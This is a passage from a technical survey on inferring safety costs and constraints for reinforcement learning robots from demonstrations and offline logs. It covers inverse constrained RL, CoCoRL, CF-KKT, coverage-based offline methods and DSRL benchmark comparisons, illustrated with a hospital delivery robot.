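If an evaluator needs 30 seconds per episode, RLSF's 890 labels for Point Circle take about 7 hours and TraCeS's 5,830 take about 49. SABRE's 70 or so labels would take minutes, but they come from a much smaller problem, so the difference is weak evidence about the methods. In all these experiments, a program supplied the labels or preferences. People make mistakes and disagree about borderline cases, and SABRE is the most vulnerable to these errors and disagreements because it permanently discards every classifier that contradicts a label.

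Engineers can also test the finished policy with new labels, and this test is valid even if the cost model is wrong. As in the previous section, about 3,000 episodes without a violation would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the policy's episodes are unsafe. The test would take more episode labels than RLSF used to learn the cost in Point Circle, Car Circle or Hopper.

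## Can the cost be inferred from safe demonstrations?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers unknown constraints from demonstrations by agents that obey them. Suppose a porter delivers medicine on the same wards as the hospital robot. If he always walks around one ward, although going through it would save two minutes, there may be a rule against going through. The robot can learn about safety from his route without him labelling anything.

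The reasoning only works if the robot knows what the porter is trying to achieve and the porter is good at achieving it. If he has never heard of the shortcut, the robot will infer a rule that doesn't exist. It will make the same mistake if the ward door is usually locked and its model of the dynamics leaves this out, because the shortcut is then faster only in the model. If the robot underestimates how much time matters, it will see the detour as an arbitrary choice rather than evidence of a rule, and may later walk through a ward it should have avoided.

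### The likelihood of a rule

Scobee and Sastry (2020) turned the inference into a maximum-likelihood problem with a known reward. The standard model assumes that experts choose among the permitted routes at random, but take routes with a higher reward exponentially more often. If the dynamics are deterministic and $C$ is the set of forbidden state-action pairs, a permitted route $\xi$ with total reward $r(\xi)$ has probability

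$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{r(\xi)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi'\text{ permitted by }C}e^{r(\xi')},$$

and a forbidden route has probability zero. For $n$ demonstrations that $C$ permits, the log-likelihood is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n r(\xi_i)-n\log Z(C).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the rule, so the likelihood is highest for rules that make $Z$ small without forbidding any demonstration. These rules forbid high-reward routes that no demonstrator took.

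Suppose the shortcut has a reward of 5, the main corridor 3 and a longer corridor 2. In ten trips, the porter takes the main corridor seven times and the longer one three times. With a rule against the shortcut, each trip is 6.4 times as likely as without one, and all ten together are more than 100 million times as likely. If the shortcut had a reward of only 1, the rule would make the ten trips just 2.6 times as likely. Demonstrations that avoid a route are therefore strong evidence of a rule against it only if the route is otherwise attractive.

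Maximising the likelihood alone would forbid every route the porter didn't use, since each ban makes $Z$ smaller. Scobee and Sastry therefore look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations.

In large problems, an algorithm can't list all routes to compute $Z$. Malik and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to continuous states and actions by alternating between two updates. The algorithm first trains a policy to maximise reward under the current constraint. It then compares this policy with the expert and tightens the constraint where the policy goes and the expert doesn't. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the whole procedure as three nested optimisation problems:

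$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)\big].$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $J_{r-\lambda c}$ is the expected total of the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The inner problem finds the learner's best policy for this penalised reward. The two outer problems adjust the penalty weight $\lambda$ and the cost $c$ until the learner can no longer do better than the expert.

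The violations happen in the early rounds, when the estimated constraint is still loose and the learner's policy takes shortcuts that the expert avoids. In the example, a policy that follows the same probability model without any rule takes the shortcut in 84% of episodes. The algorithm needs this contrast between the learner and the expert to learn the constraint, so it should run in a simulator, not on a hospital ward. Versions published in 2024 by Subramanian and colleagues and by Xu and Liu account for uncertainty to reduce the risk of violations. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) point out in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* that these versions still have to collect data by interacting with the environment.

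### Many costs explain the same expert

Even unlimited demonstrations from a perfect expert don't determine the cost. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) therefore estimate the whole set of costs that could explain the expert's behavior. They assume that the reward is known, and estimate the dynamics and the expert's policy from data.

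Their analysis rests on the reward advantage of an action, which is the change in total reward if the agent takes that action once and follows the expert afterwards. In the simplest case, the cumulative limit is zero and costs are never negative, so the expert may not incur any cost at all. The demonstrations then determine the following:

| Does the expert take the action? | Would it increase the reward? | Cost in the feasible set |
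|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Zero |
| No | Yes | Above zero, by an unknown amount |
| No | No | Zero by convention |

The last row is a convention because the expert would have no reason to take such an action even if it were allowed. Yue and colleagues follow Scobee and Sastry and keep the set of forbidden pairs as small as possible. In two of their four grid worlds, the learned constraints therefore left out some forbidden squares that the expert would not have benefited from entering. This does no harm as long as the robot has the same task as the expert. If the pharmacy moves and one of those squares is now on the fastest route, the learned constraints will not keep the robot out of it.

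With a cumulative limit above zero, the analysis requires an expert who never randomises. If some unused action would bring more reward, this expert's expected cost must be exactly at the limit, because otherwise the expert could occasionally take the better action and still stay within the limit. The assumption excludes many sensible experts, including one who follows the best permitted policy in the first section's example, which takes the shortcut in half of all episodes. The demonstrations also can't determine the scale of the cost, since doubling both the cost and the limit doesn't change the expert's behaviour.

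The dynamics matter even when the limit is zero. To tell whether an unused action would have paid more, the learner has to know where it leads. Let $\Delta_r$ be the smallest non-zero size of the reward advantage, and let $H$ be the effective horizon. If rewards and costs are at most 1, the number of samples that Yue and colleagues need is at most of order

$$\frac{|S||A|H^6}{\Delta_r^2\,\varepsilon^2},$$

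ignoring logarithms, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in predicted total costs. If the forbidden shortcut saves one minute instead of two, the bound is four times as high.

BEAR and PCSE are two strategies for collecting these samples. BEAR sends the agent wherever the bound on the cost error is largest. PCSE considers only policies that might still be optimal, and it learned fastest among six exploration strategies in the grid worlds. Neither makes exploration safe, because BEAR ignores the cost while it explores and PCSE restricts only the estimated cost, with some slack.

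### Safe demonstrations without known rewards

The robot often can't know what each porter was trying to achieve. One may be fetching blood samples while another is on a break. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses only the fact that the demonstrations are safe, and doesn't infer costs from the rewards that demonstrators passed up. Its method, CoCoRL, assumes that costs are linear in known features and that the limits apply to cumulative cost. It allows for demonstrators who have different goals and pursue them badly.

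A policy's expected total cost is $\langle\Phi^\pi,\gamma\rangle$, where $\Phi^\pi$ holds its expected feature totals. If the robot picks one of several safe policies at random before each episode, its expected cost is a weighted average of theirs, so the mixture is safe too. This holds for any number of constraints. Because the cost depends only on the feature totals, every policy with the same totals as some mixture of demonstrations is safe, even if it behaves quite differently from all of them. The totals of all such mixtures form the convex hull of the demonstrations' totals, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. CoCoRL uses this hull to identify safe policies without estimating the weights $\gamma$ or the cost limit.

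Suppose the robot has watched three porters, whose totals for speed and closeness are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3). A new policy has totals (2, 1). This equals one half of (4, 0) plus one third of (0, 3) plus one sixth of (0, 0), so the robot can certify it. The robot rejects a policy with totals (3, 2), because it would need three quarters of (4, 0) and two thirds of (0, 3), and those weights add up to more than one.

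If the true rule is that speed and closeness together may not exceed 6, this rejection is unnecessary, because 3 + 2 is 5. But the three demonstrations are also consistent with a rule that three times the speed plus four times the closeness may not exceed 12, and under that rule (3, 2) scores 17. The robot can't tell the two rules apart until it sees another safe demonstration. One at (2, 4) would be enough, because (3, 2) lies halfway between (2, 4) and (4, 0).

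Lindner and colleagues prove that this caution is unavoidable. For every policy outside the hull, there are rewards and costs under which all the demonstrators behaved optimally and that policy is unsafe. They prove this by taking the hull as the true safe set. A single linear constraint can separate any one point from the hull, so knowing that there is only one constraint wouldn't help the robot.

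CoCoRL doesn't assume that speed or closeness is bad. Without the porter at (0, 0), the hull would shrink to the line between the other two porters, and the robot could no longer certify (2, 1), even though a point on that line has the same closeness and more speed. A designer who knows that none of the weights is negative could also certify every policy whose totals are all at or below those of some point in the hull.

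If the demonstrators are optimal as well as safe, we can again infer that any policy that would have earned a demonstrator more reward must be unsafe. An appendix by Lindner and colleagues uses this inference to identify unsafe policies. Suppose the porter at (2, 4) has a linear reward and strictly prefers his route to staying at (0, 0). Then (3, 6), one and a half times as far in the same direction, would have given him even more reward, so if such a policy exists, it must be unsafe. The robot can therefore infer an inner boundary of the safe set from the demonstrators' safety and an outer boundary from their optimality, but the policies in between remain undecided.

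### How many demonstrations, and how many trips each

The hull can support good policies only if the demonstrations reach the corners of the true safe set. Lindner and colleagues show that this happens eventually if every demonstrator is optimal for some linear reward and the robot's new tasks come from the same distribution as theirs. If the true safe set has 16 corners, their bound requires 1,843 demonstrators to keep the probability of losing any reward below 5%. For 1,000 corners it requires about 198,000, and the number of corners can grow very fast with the number of features. A second bound covers demonstrators who are only approximately optimal. With 16 corners, four features, an effective horizon of 10 and a rationality parameter of 1, this bound exceeds $10^{18}$, so it proves that the method converges but is too large to usefully estimate how fast.

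The robot also has to estimate each porter's feature totals from a finite number of trips. With $k$ demonstrators, $m$ constraints and $d$ features, the theorem of Lindner and colleagues requires

$$\frac{d\,H\log(mk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

trips per demonstrator to ensure that certified policies exceed a limit by at most $\varepsilon$. This appears to be too small when there are fewer features than effective steps, because the printed proof leaves out the squares in McDiarmid's inequality, the concentration bound on which it relies. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the total costs gives

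$$\frac{H^2\log(mk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For the three porters, with one constraint, $H=10$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the printed formula gives 164 trips per porter and the second formula gives 819. That is consistent with the 600 episodes needed to check a single policy to the same accuracy.

To avoid any violation of the limit, the robot can put a confidence region around each porter's average and certify only points that lie inside every hull these regions allow. The point (2, 1) still passes if each total may be off by 0.2, but fails if each may be off by 0.5. This guaranteed hull may be empty when there are few trips per porter, and it takes a lot of computation when there are many features. Lindner and colleagues note that having only one trajectory from each demonstrator requires a further assumption, such as that every trajectory was safe and not just the policy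 on average.

### Learning to drive from other people's turns

In the driving test, a simulated car approaches a four-way intersection and can turn left, turn right or go straight. Four hidden constraints limit how often it may speed, follow too closely, crash or leave the road. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL found policies with high reward. Every policy it found inside the hull was safe under the hidden constraints. When the optimiser found no such policy, which happened mainly with small hulls, the car used a default controller that stops before the intersection and gets no reward.

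CoCoRL stayed safe when the task or the other drivers changed. In one test, it learned only from left and right turns and then had to drive straight. In another, it learned among defensive drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. An imitation method that reused the demonstrators' policies performed much worse on the new task and became unsafe among aggressive drivers. The constraint on feature totals still applies when the dynamics change, as long as the car recalculates a policy's totals for the new traffic, whereas a copied policy is not adjusted.

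These results depend on a helpful choice of features. For simplicity, Lindner and colleagues gave CoCoRL only the four features that count unsafe events, so it had to learn how often those events may occur but not which events matter. With the other features included, it would have needed more varied demonstrations to infer that, say, turning left is harmless. The limits were also loose, allowing crashes in up to 5% of steps, and the test used only five random seeds.

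### A separate cost or a lower reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method from which ICRL developed, infers a reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal without any constraint. If the porter avoids a ward, the learner infers that the ward has a low reward. Hugessen and colleagues argued in 2024 that this method may be enough. In the three nested problems above, the cost appears only multiplied by the penalty weight, so a learner can merge the two into a single correction to the reward and solve two nested problems instead of three. In their experiments, this simplification performed at least as well as full ICRL.

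Yue and colleagues (2025) agree that the proposed reward correction is easier to train. Their bound on the number of samples needed to learn a cost is $H^2$ times their bound for a reward correction, where $H$ is the effective horizon, so it is 100 times as large when $H = 10$. The extra factor comes from estimating which avoided actions would have earned more reward. Both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the gap is unavoidable, but the reward correction converged faster in four grid worlds.

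A reward correction learned from demonstrations can fail when the robot moves to a new environment. Suppose an unsafe route has a reward of 2 and a safe one a reward of 1, and the expert takes the safe one. A correction of −1.1 on the unsafe route lowers its reward to 0.9, which explains the expert's choice. In a second environment, the unsafe route has a reward of 2.1 and the safe one 0.9. The corrected reward of the unsafe route is now 1.0, so the robot takes it. A robot that had learned never to enter the unsafe place would still take the safe route.

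A correction of −5 would have worked in both buildings, and it explains the expert's behavior just as well. But the demonstrations don't determine the size of the correction, and a large enough reward can outweigh any finite correction. In the grid-world tests, the reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 in training to 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four new environments, and moves also became less reliable. The learned corrections led to unsafe policies, while the policies based on learned costs stopped violating the constraints as training went on.

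However, the guarantee for learned costs covers only state-action pairs that were both forbidden and tempting in the old environment and are both again in the new one. It also requires a cumulative cost limit of zero. Under a higher limit, an agent may visit any pair some of the time, and Yue and colleagues no longer guarantee safety. They still expect costs to transfer better than corrections, because costs don't depend on the old reward.

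Lindner and colleagues show that under cumulative limits, a reward alone can fail to ensure safety even when the setting stays the same. In their example, an agent may take each of two actions at most half the time, so it must choose between them with equal probability. As with the shortcut and the detour in the first section, no reward makes such a mixture the only optimal policy, so the agent may settle on an unsafe one. Adding a shared penalty doesn't fix this, because experts with different rewards can face the same limits. If one values the two actions equally and another prefers the second, no single penalty makes both of them indifferent. In grid-world tests over 100 random seeds, none of three variants of inverse reinforcement learning produced safe policies, including one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards.

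The answer depends on how the robot will use the result. A reward correction takes less work and may be good enough for a fixed task in a fixed building with places the robot must never enter. A robot that has to respect a cumulative limit, or that will later get other tasks, needs a separate cost.

### Asking for informative demonstrations

A demonstration teaches the learner little about an obstacle if the demonstrator never comes near it. In a square room ten metres across with a pillar two metres wide in the middle, fewer than half of the straight lines between random points on two opposite walls touch the pillar. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) therefore lets the learner choose where each demonstration starts and ends. Its method, GP-ACL, assumes that the dynamics are known and that the demonstrator looks for a short path,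 so the constraint is the only unknown.

GP-ACL uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solutions of constrained problems. Any small change that would improve such a solution would violate a constraint. For example, apart from the effects of the dynamics, a shortest path bends only where an obstacle forces it to. The points where it bends lie on the edge of the forbidden region, and the KKT conditions also give the direction of the region from each point. GP-ACL fits a Gaussian process to these points and directions.

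To choose the next demonstration, the algorithm draws several plausible constraint functions from the Gaussian process. It finds the point on the edge of each one where the Gaussian process is least certain, then picks a start and a goal such that the shortest path between them should press against the obstacle at that point. Since the obstacle could bulge outwards or inwards there, the algorithm prepares one start and goal pair for each case. After the demonstrations, it refits the Gaussian process and repeats the procedure.

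Qiu and colleagues tested GP-ACL on a simulated wheeled robot with four state variables, a simulated quadcopter with twelve, and a real robot arm with seven joints. GP-ACL recovered the constraints more accurately than a version that chose starts and goals at random. The demonstrator never has to break the constraint but must perform on request, so the method doesn't suit existing recordings.

### Inventing the unsafe examples

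ICRL compares the demonstrations with the robot's own early violations, but a robot that has a fixed set of demonstrations and is not allowed to explore has no such violations to compare. ICSDICE, a method for this offline case by Quan and colleagues (2024), instead uses a second dataset, recorded by policies that may have broken the constraint. The robot commits no violations during training, but some may have occurred when the data was collected.

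Zhang and colleagues replace that second dataset with simulated behaviour. Their method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), assumes that the reward is known and the constraint applies at each step, but that the constraint itself and the dynamics are unknown. It first learns a dynamics model from the expert's recorded steps. It then adds random noise to the actions in a short stretch of a demonstration and uses the model to predict the result. If the altered actions would have earned more reward than the expert's, including an estimate of future reward, the method treats the predicted path as unsafe. It trains a neural network to give such paths a high constraint value and the expert's own steps a value of zero or less. Another part of the training objective is based on the KKT conditions.

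This applies the inference about the porter's shortcut to stretches of a few steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that the inference is valid if the expert is globally optimal and the predictions of dynamics and future reward are exact. If every imagined step were permitted, the expert could have taken that path and done better, which contradicts the expert's optimality. So at least one step must break the constraint.

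The proof doesn't identify which step is unsafe, a problem that also arises when a person labels a whole episode unsafe. CF-KKT raises the average constraint value along the entire path, so it can also mark harmless steps as unsafe. Errors in the dynamics model also cause errors in the cost. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot could take a corner at full speed, the method infers a safety constraint against it, even though the robot physically can't do it. The risk grows with distance from the demonstrations, because the model was trained only on the expert's data.

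When the form of the constraint is known and only one number is missing, such as the position of a wall, a simpler version of the method estimates that number from one expert trajectory per task. For a simulated running robot, it placed the wall at −2.98 when the true value was −3. For a four-legged robot, whose demonstrations were further from optimal, it estimated −2.05 instead of −3, about one unit too cautious. ICSDICE, with additional data, estimated −3.99, which would have let the robot almost one unit into the forbidden area.

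The first tests on constraints of unknown shape used four mazes. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe areas, divided by the total area the two cover together, and it averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. Each method's map marked the worst-rated 15% of positions as unsafe, so the comparison tests how well a method locates the unsafe area but not how well it estimates its size. A planner spent an average of 7.5% of its time in unsafe places with CF-KKT's maps and 18% with ICSDICE's. Even with the true map, it spent almost 3% there because the controller cut across corners.

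The hardest tests used simulated robots with many joints. CF-KKT learned the constraint from 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE used the same steps plus 200,000 from policies that could be unsafe. The table gives the results for three of the five tasks, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Task | Violating steps per 1,000: ICSDICE | Violating steps per 1,000: CF-KKT | Return: ICSDICE | Return: CF-KKT |
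|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 87.5 | 2.8 | 1,257 | 1,130 |
| Blocked Ant | 82.3 | 15.3 | 2,265 | 2,449 |
| Blocked Hopper | 110.6 | 17.6 | 420 | 454 |

Across the five tasks, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% relative to the older method, ICSDICE. The size of the improvement is uncertain because ICSDICE's results varied widely between seeds (on the Ant task, the standard deviation was larger than the mean). The comparison still suggests that a good model of the dynamics can partly replace unsafe data. However, the constraint in these tasks applies to every step, and even the best of the three policies in the table broke it about three times in 1,000 steps.

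## Can the cost be estimated from a fixed set of past data?

Suppose a hospital has a year of records from its delivery robots and allows no new trials. Each entry holds a state, an action, the next state and a cost reading, so the log contains evidence about both the cost and the dynamics. But an agent limited to the log can't reduce its uncertainty about an action by exploring or asking a nurse. If no robot in the log ever drove past a patient, the agent can't infer anything about the cost of doing so without an assumption such as the linear cost model.

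### Coverage

Let $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of policy $\pi$'s steps that fall on a state-action pair, and $\mu_D(s,a)$ the share of log entries that do. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, measure how well a log covers a policy by

$$C^\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)}.$$

If driving past a patient makes up 2% of the log and 20% of a new policy's steps, $C^\pi$ is at least 10. If the log contains no such entry, $C^\pi$ is infinite.

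All-policy coverage requires a finite bound on this ratio for every policy, so an algorithm can estimate the cost of any policy it considers. Single-policy coverage, also called partial coverage, requires a bound for only one policy, usually the best safe one. This can be enough to find a policy that does almost as well as that one, but the cost of other policies may remain unknown. A log from cautious operators may cover the best safe policy well, but it can't provide all-policy coverage because some policies take risks the operators avoided.

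The dynamics also affect coverage. Suppose that at each of ten steps, the logging policy picks the new policy's action with probability one half. If the robot passes through the same ten positions whatever actions it takes, the ratio is 2. If every choice leads to a different part of the building, the ratio at the last step is $2^{10}=1{,}024$.

### Reweighting whole episodes

Importance weighting estimates a policy's total cost without a model of either the cost or the dynamics. An episode's probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio

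$$\rho=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_D(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_D$ is the logging policy. Multiplying each episode's total cost by $\rho$ and averaging over the log gives an estimate that is correct on average. This requires knowing $\pi_D$, which must have a positive probability for every action that $\pi$ might take.

The weakness of this method is that it multiplies probability ratios across all the steps of an episode. In the ten-step example with a deterministic new policy, one episode in 1,024 matches the policy at every step and gets a weight of 1,024, while the rest get zero. A log of 10,000 episodes therefore contains about 10 useful ones. With ten episodes and total costs between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of almost 4. Reducing the margin to 0.5 requires 600 matching episodes, so the hospital would need about 614,000 logged episodes, or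 629 million if episodes had twenty steps.

When few episodes match, rare accidents also tend to be missing from them. If the new policy causes a serious accident in one episode out of 20, there is a 60% chance that ten matching episodes contain none. The method works much better when the two policies are similar. If the logging policy picks the desired action 90% of the time, about 3,500 of the 10,000 episodes match.

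### Testing a policy before anyone runs it

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposes algorithms that may return no answer. In the general scheme, the algorithm splits the data into two parts and uses the first to choose a candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass a safety test. For the test, it computes an upper bound on the candidate's cost from the second part, which it did not use to choose the candidate. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found", and the hospital can keep its existing policy.

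Suppose the robot's limit is 8 and each part has 5,000 episodes. With a 90% match per step, about 1,740 test episodes match, and a policy with an average cost of 7.2 passes because its upper bound is about 7.5. With a 50% match, only about five test episodes match and the margin is about 5.5, so even a policy with an average cost of 3 fails because its upper bound is about 8.5.

Thomas and colleagues use this split for prediction tasks, but not in their reinforcement learning example, which adjusts insulin doses for type 1 diabetes. There, the user supplies a few candidates, each a probability distribution over dosing rules, and the algorithm tests them all on the same data. To allow for the repeated tests, it divides the permitted failure probability among the bounds. With five candidates and an overall limit of 5%, each bound may fail with probability 0.8%. The data come from drawing one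 dosing rule per day, so the importance weight is a single ratio for the whole day instead of a product over its doses.

In 200 trials on a metabolic simulator, Thomas and colleagues' algorithm never made a change that increased low blood sugar, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A comparison method that only penalised low blood sugar often made it more common. But the algorithm's constraint is relative to the current treatment, so it doesn't enforce a fixed limit. The algorithm also uses Student's t-test, which is only approximate here and can be unreliable when a few large weights dominate the average.

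### Estimating the cost one step at a time

Fitted Q evaluation, by Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, avoids the product of weights. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. Starting from an initial guess $Q_0$, the algorithm computes a target for every log entry $i$,

$$y_i=c_i+Q_{k-1}\big(s'_i,\pi(s'_i)\big),$$

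and fits $Q_k$ to these targets by regression. (Le and colleagues also discount future costs.) If $Q_0$ is zero, the first round estimates the cost of one step, the second round the cost of two steps, and so on. The logged next states supply the information about the dynamics.

Fitted Q evaluation inserts the new policy's action at the next state, so it can combine pieces of different episodes. Suppose one logged robot goes through a ward door and turns back, and another starts inside the ward and passes a bed. No episode goes through the door and past the bed, so importance weighting has no episode to reweight, but fitted Q evaluation can join the two pieces. This helps only if different routes lead to the same states. If every choice leads to a new state, the last step still has only about 10 useful entries in 10,000 episodes.

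Le and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, the error in a policy's total cost is at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{C_{\text{all}}}\,(2d+\varepsilon),$$

where $H$ is the effective horizon, and $C_{\text{all}}$ measures coverage for all sequences of policies, including those that switch policy at every step. The term $\varepsilon$ shrinks as one over the square root of the number of entries. The term $d$ measures how poorly the chosen class of functions fits, and more data do not reduce it. With $H=10$ and $C_{\text{all}}=4$, the factor in front is about 60, so predicting a total to within 0.5 requires $\varepsilon$ below 0.01 even if $d$ is zero.

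The full algorithm searches for a good policy by repeatedly adjusting a penalty on cost. It needs all-policy coverage because it has to evaluate every policy it tries. The guarantee for the whole procedure gives only relaxed feasibility. As printed, it allows cost to exceed its limit by at least twice the largest per-step cost, however much data there is, although the text describes the constraints as approximately satisfied. In early experiments, the policy did better than this bound suggests, staying within its limit on a small grid with 5,000 logged episodes. On a car-racing task, fitted Q evaluation was more accurate than three importance-weighting methods.

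### A bound that needs only partial coverage

An algorithm that adjusts a penalty may try unsafe policies along the way, even if its final policy is safe. With partial coverage, its cost estimates for those intermediate policies are unreliable, so it sets the penalty wrongly. Ko and colleagues avoid this with PDOCRL, which treats the ratios $w=\mu/\mu_D$ as unknowns and caps them at $C^*$. The cap restricts the optimisation to behaviour that the log supports.

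With $n$ entries, the returned policy's average reward per step falls short of the best safe policy's by at most an amount of order

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(m\,|\mathcal W|\,|\Pi|\,|\mathcal Q|/\delta\big)}{n}},$$

and its average cost exceeds the limit by at most the same amount. Here $m$ is the number of constraints, and $\mathcal W$, $\Pi$ and $\mathcal Q$ are the sets of ratios, policies and value functions that the algorithm considers. For an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the data requirement grows as $(C^*)^2/\varepsilon^2$. In the ten-step example, moving from a ratio of 2 to a ratio of 1,024 multiplies it by about 262,000.

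The theorem assumes that log entries are independent, that some policy is strictly within every limit, and that an upper bound $C^*$ on the coverage ratio of the best safe policy is known. The candidate sets must also contain the best safe policy, its ratios and the value functions of every policy in $\Pi$, even though the log only has to cover the best one. In Ko and colleagues' comparison, two of four earlier algorithms needed full coverage, and the other two needed the log's distribution or a reference policy.

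The theorem assumes the reward and cost are known, so its bound covers only uncertainty about the dynamics. PDOCRL uses the cost only at logged state-action pairs, and only in an average. Noisy cost readings with the correct mean should therefore also work if every entry in the data has one, but Ko and colleagues don't prove this.

### Pessimistic methods on the DSRL logs

Most practical methods use neural networks and have no such guarantee for the policies they train. Instead, they penalise behaviour the log doesn't support. Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ) penalises actions that are unsafe or absent from the data. COptiDICE reweights the logged state-action pairs to represent a better policy that satisfies the cost limit, then imitates the reweighted data. Ko and colleagues give a counterexample with two states and two actions in which this imitation step, run on a finite sample,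 returns a worse policy with constant probability, even though the same weights would give the best policy with unlimited data.

Researchers usually compare methods on Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), a collection of 38 logs from simulated robots and cars, described in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025). Every transition is labeled with its true cost, so DSRL doesn't test how methods handle missing or noisy cost labels. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is within the limit in new simulations.

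*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, FOCAL, with seven others on 26 tasks. For six of the eight methods, the table gives the number of tasks on which the method stayed within the limit and its average reward. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest episode return in each log and 1 is the highest.

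| Method | Tasks within the limit (of 26) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | 2 | 0.50 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 10 | 0.49 |
| CPQ | 12 | 0.09 |
| LSPC | 15 | 0.51 |
| FISOR | 26 | 0.36 |
| FOCAL | 26 | 0.46 |

CPQ's average reward was zero or negative on all 12 tasks where it met the limit. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) called FISOR the state of the art for strict limits. FISOR first estimates from which states a policy can avoid every future violation. It then trains the policy to maximise reward in those states and minimise violations elsewhere. The estimate assumes a good action at the next state, and FISOR considers only actions similar to those in the log to avoid picking one whose danger it underestimates. FOCAL uses the same estimate but trains the policy differently.

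Even 26 out of 26 is weaker evidence than it looks, because each result is an average over three training runs with 20 test episodes each. On one navigation task, FOCAL's average cost was 0.65 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Since costs can't be negative, at least one of the three runs must have exceeded the limit.

Scores from different studies aren't comparable either, because the limits differ. On the eight tasks of the Bullet suite, CPQ's average cost was 5.28 times the limit in Keswani and colleagues' study but 1.12 times the limit in Ko and colleagues' study. PDOCRL stayed within the limit on all eight tasks, but its reward was close to zero or negative on three. The older methods also did poorly in a third comparison, from *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026). Out of 15 tasks, the Constrained Decision Transformer met the limit on five, CPQ on four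 and COptiDICE on two.

### When most of the log has no cost labels

Little published work deals with logs in which only some transitions have cost labels, but there is more on missing rewards. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that setting missing rewards to zero often works well. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studies which logged states to label when the budget is limited.

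Filling in missing costs with zeros is dangerous because zero is the most optimistic guess possible, whereas a reward of zero is a pessimistic guess when rewards are never negative. Suppose passing a patient costs 0.5 and a nurse has labelled one such entry in ten. Filling the gaps with zeros gives an average of 0.05, and filling them with ones gives 0.95. If she chose the entries at random, the labelled ones alone give the right average, and the robot can still use the rest to learn the dynamics. If she labelled only the incidents she remembered, the average of the labelled entries is too high.

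Several methods replace step labels with coarser ones. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a supervisor stops each unsafe episode at its first violation, so the log has one cost label of 1 per unsafe episode. A neural network predicts after every step whether the episode will be unsafe, and each step's cost is the change in that prediction. If the predictions are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the costs are 0.1, 0, 0.6 and 0.2. The method then adds 0.1 to the last step so that the costs total 1.

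Because the totals stay the same, the change doesn't affect which policies satisfy a cumulative limit, even if the predictions are poor. It only makes the cost easier to learn from. On highway driving and robot-arm tasks, it reduced violations roughly fivefold. But for each method, the researchers trained policies with several cost limits and reported the one with the fewest violations. An engineer who has only a log may not be able to make that choice. Gelo and colleagues also note that the predictions capture correlation rather than causation, so the earlier problem with the harmless ward door remains.

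Other methods need labels for only a few whole episodes. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns a cost function from a small number of undesirable episodes and an unlabelled log, assuming that the undesirable episodes have a higher average cost. *DexDICE* (2026) uses ten safe episodes, ten high-performing ones and an unlabelled log. It met the limit on 31 of 38 DSRL tasks.

Haroon and Fleming use comparisons between short clips to score every episode in the log, then keep the episodes with the best scores and imitate them. To decide how many to keep, they check which of 200 random episodes are unsafe, meaning that their total cost exceeded the limit. They certify a selection if these checks show with 90% confidence that at most a quarter of its episodes are unsafe. The strictest selection is the top 15% of the log, which contains about 30 of the 200 checked episodes, and at most four of those may be unsafe.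 If even this selection fails, the procedure falls back on a cautious selection without a certificate. The resulting policies met the limit on 12 of 15 tasks, but only four of the 15 selections were certified. As in the earlier feedback experiments, a program supplied all the labels.

Training a policy only on episodes that meet the cost limit doesn't guarantee that the policy will meet it. On one circling task, a policy that imitated only episodes within the limit of 25 had an average cost of 44. Small imitation errors may have led it into states that its training data didn't cover.

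## What happens when the features are wrong or have to be learned?

An upper cost bound accounts for uncertainty about which function in the assumed class is the true cost, but not for the possibility that none of them is. In that case, called misspecification, an algorithm can certify an unsafe action even if every step is carried out correctly.

### A false certificate

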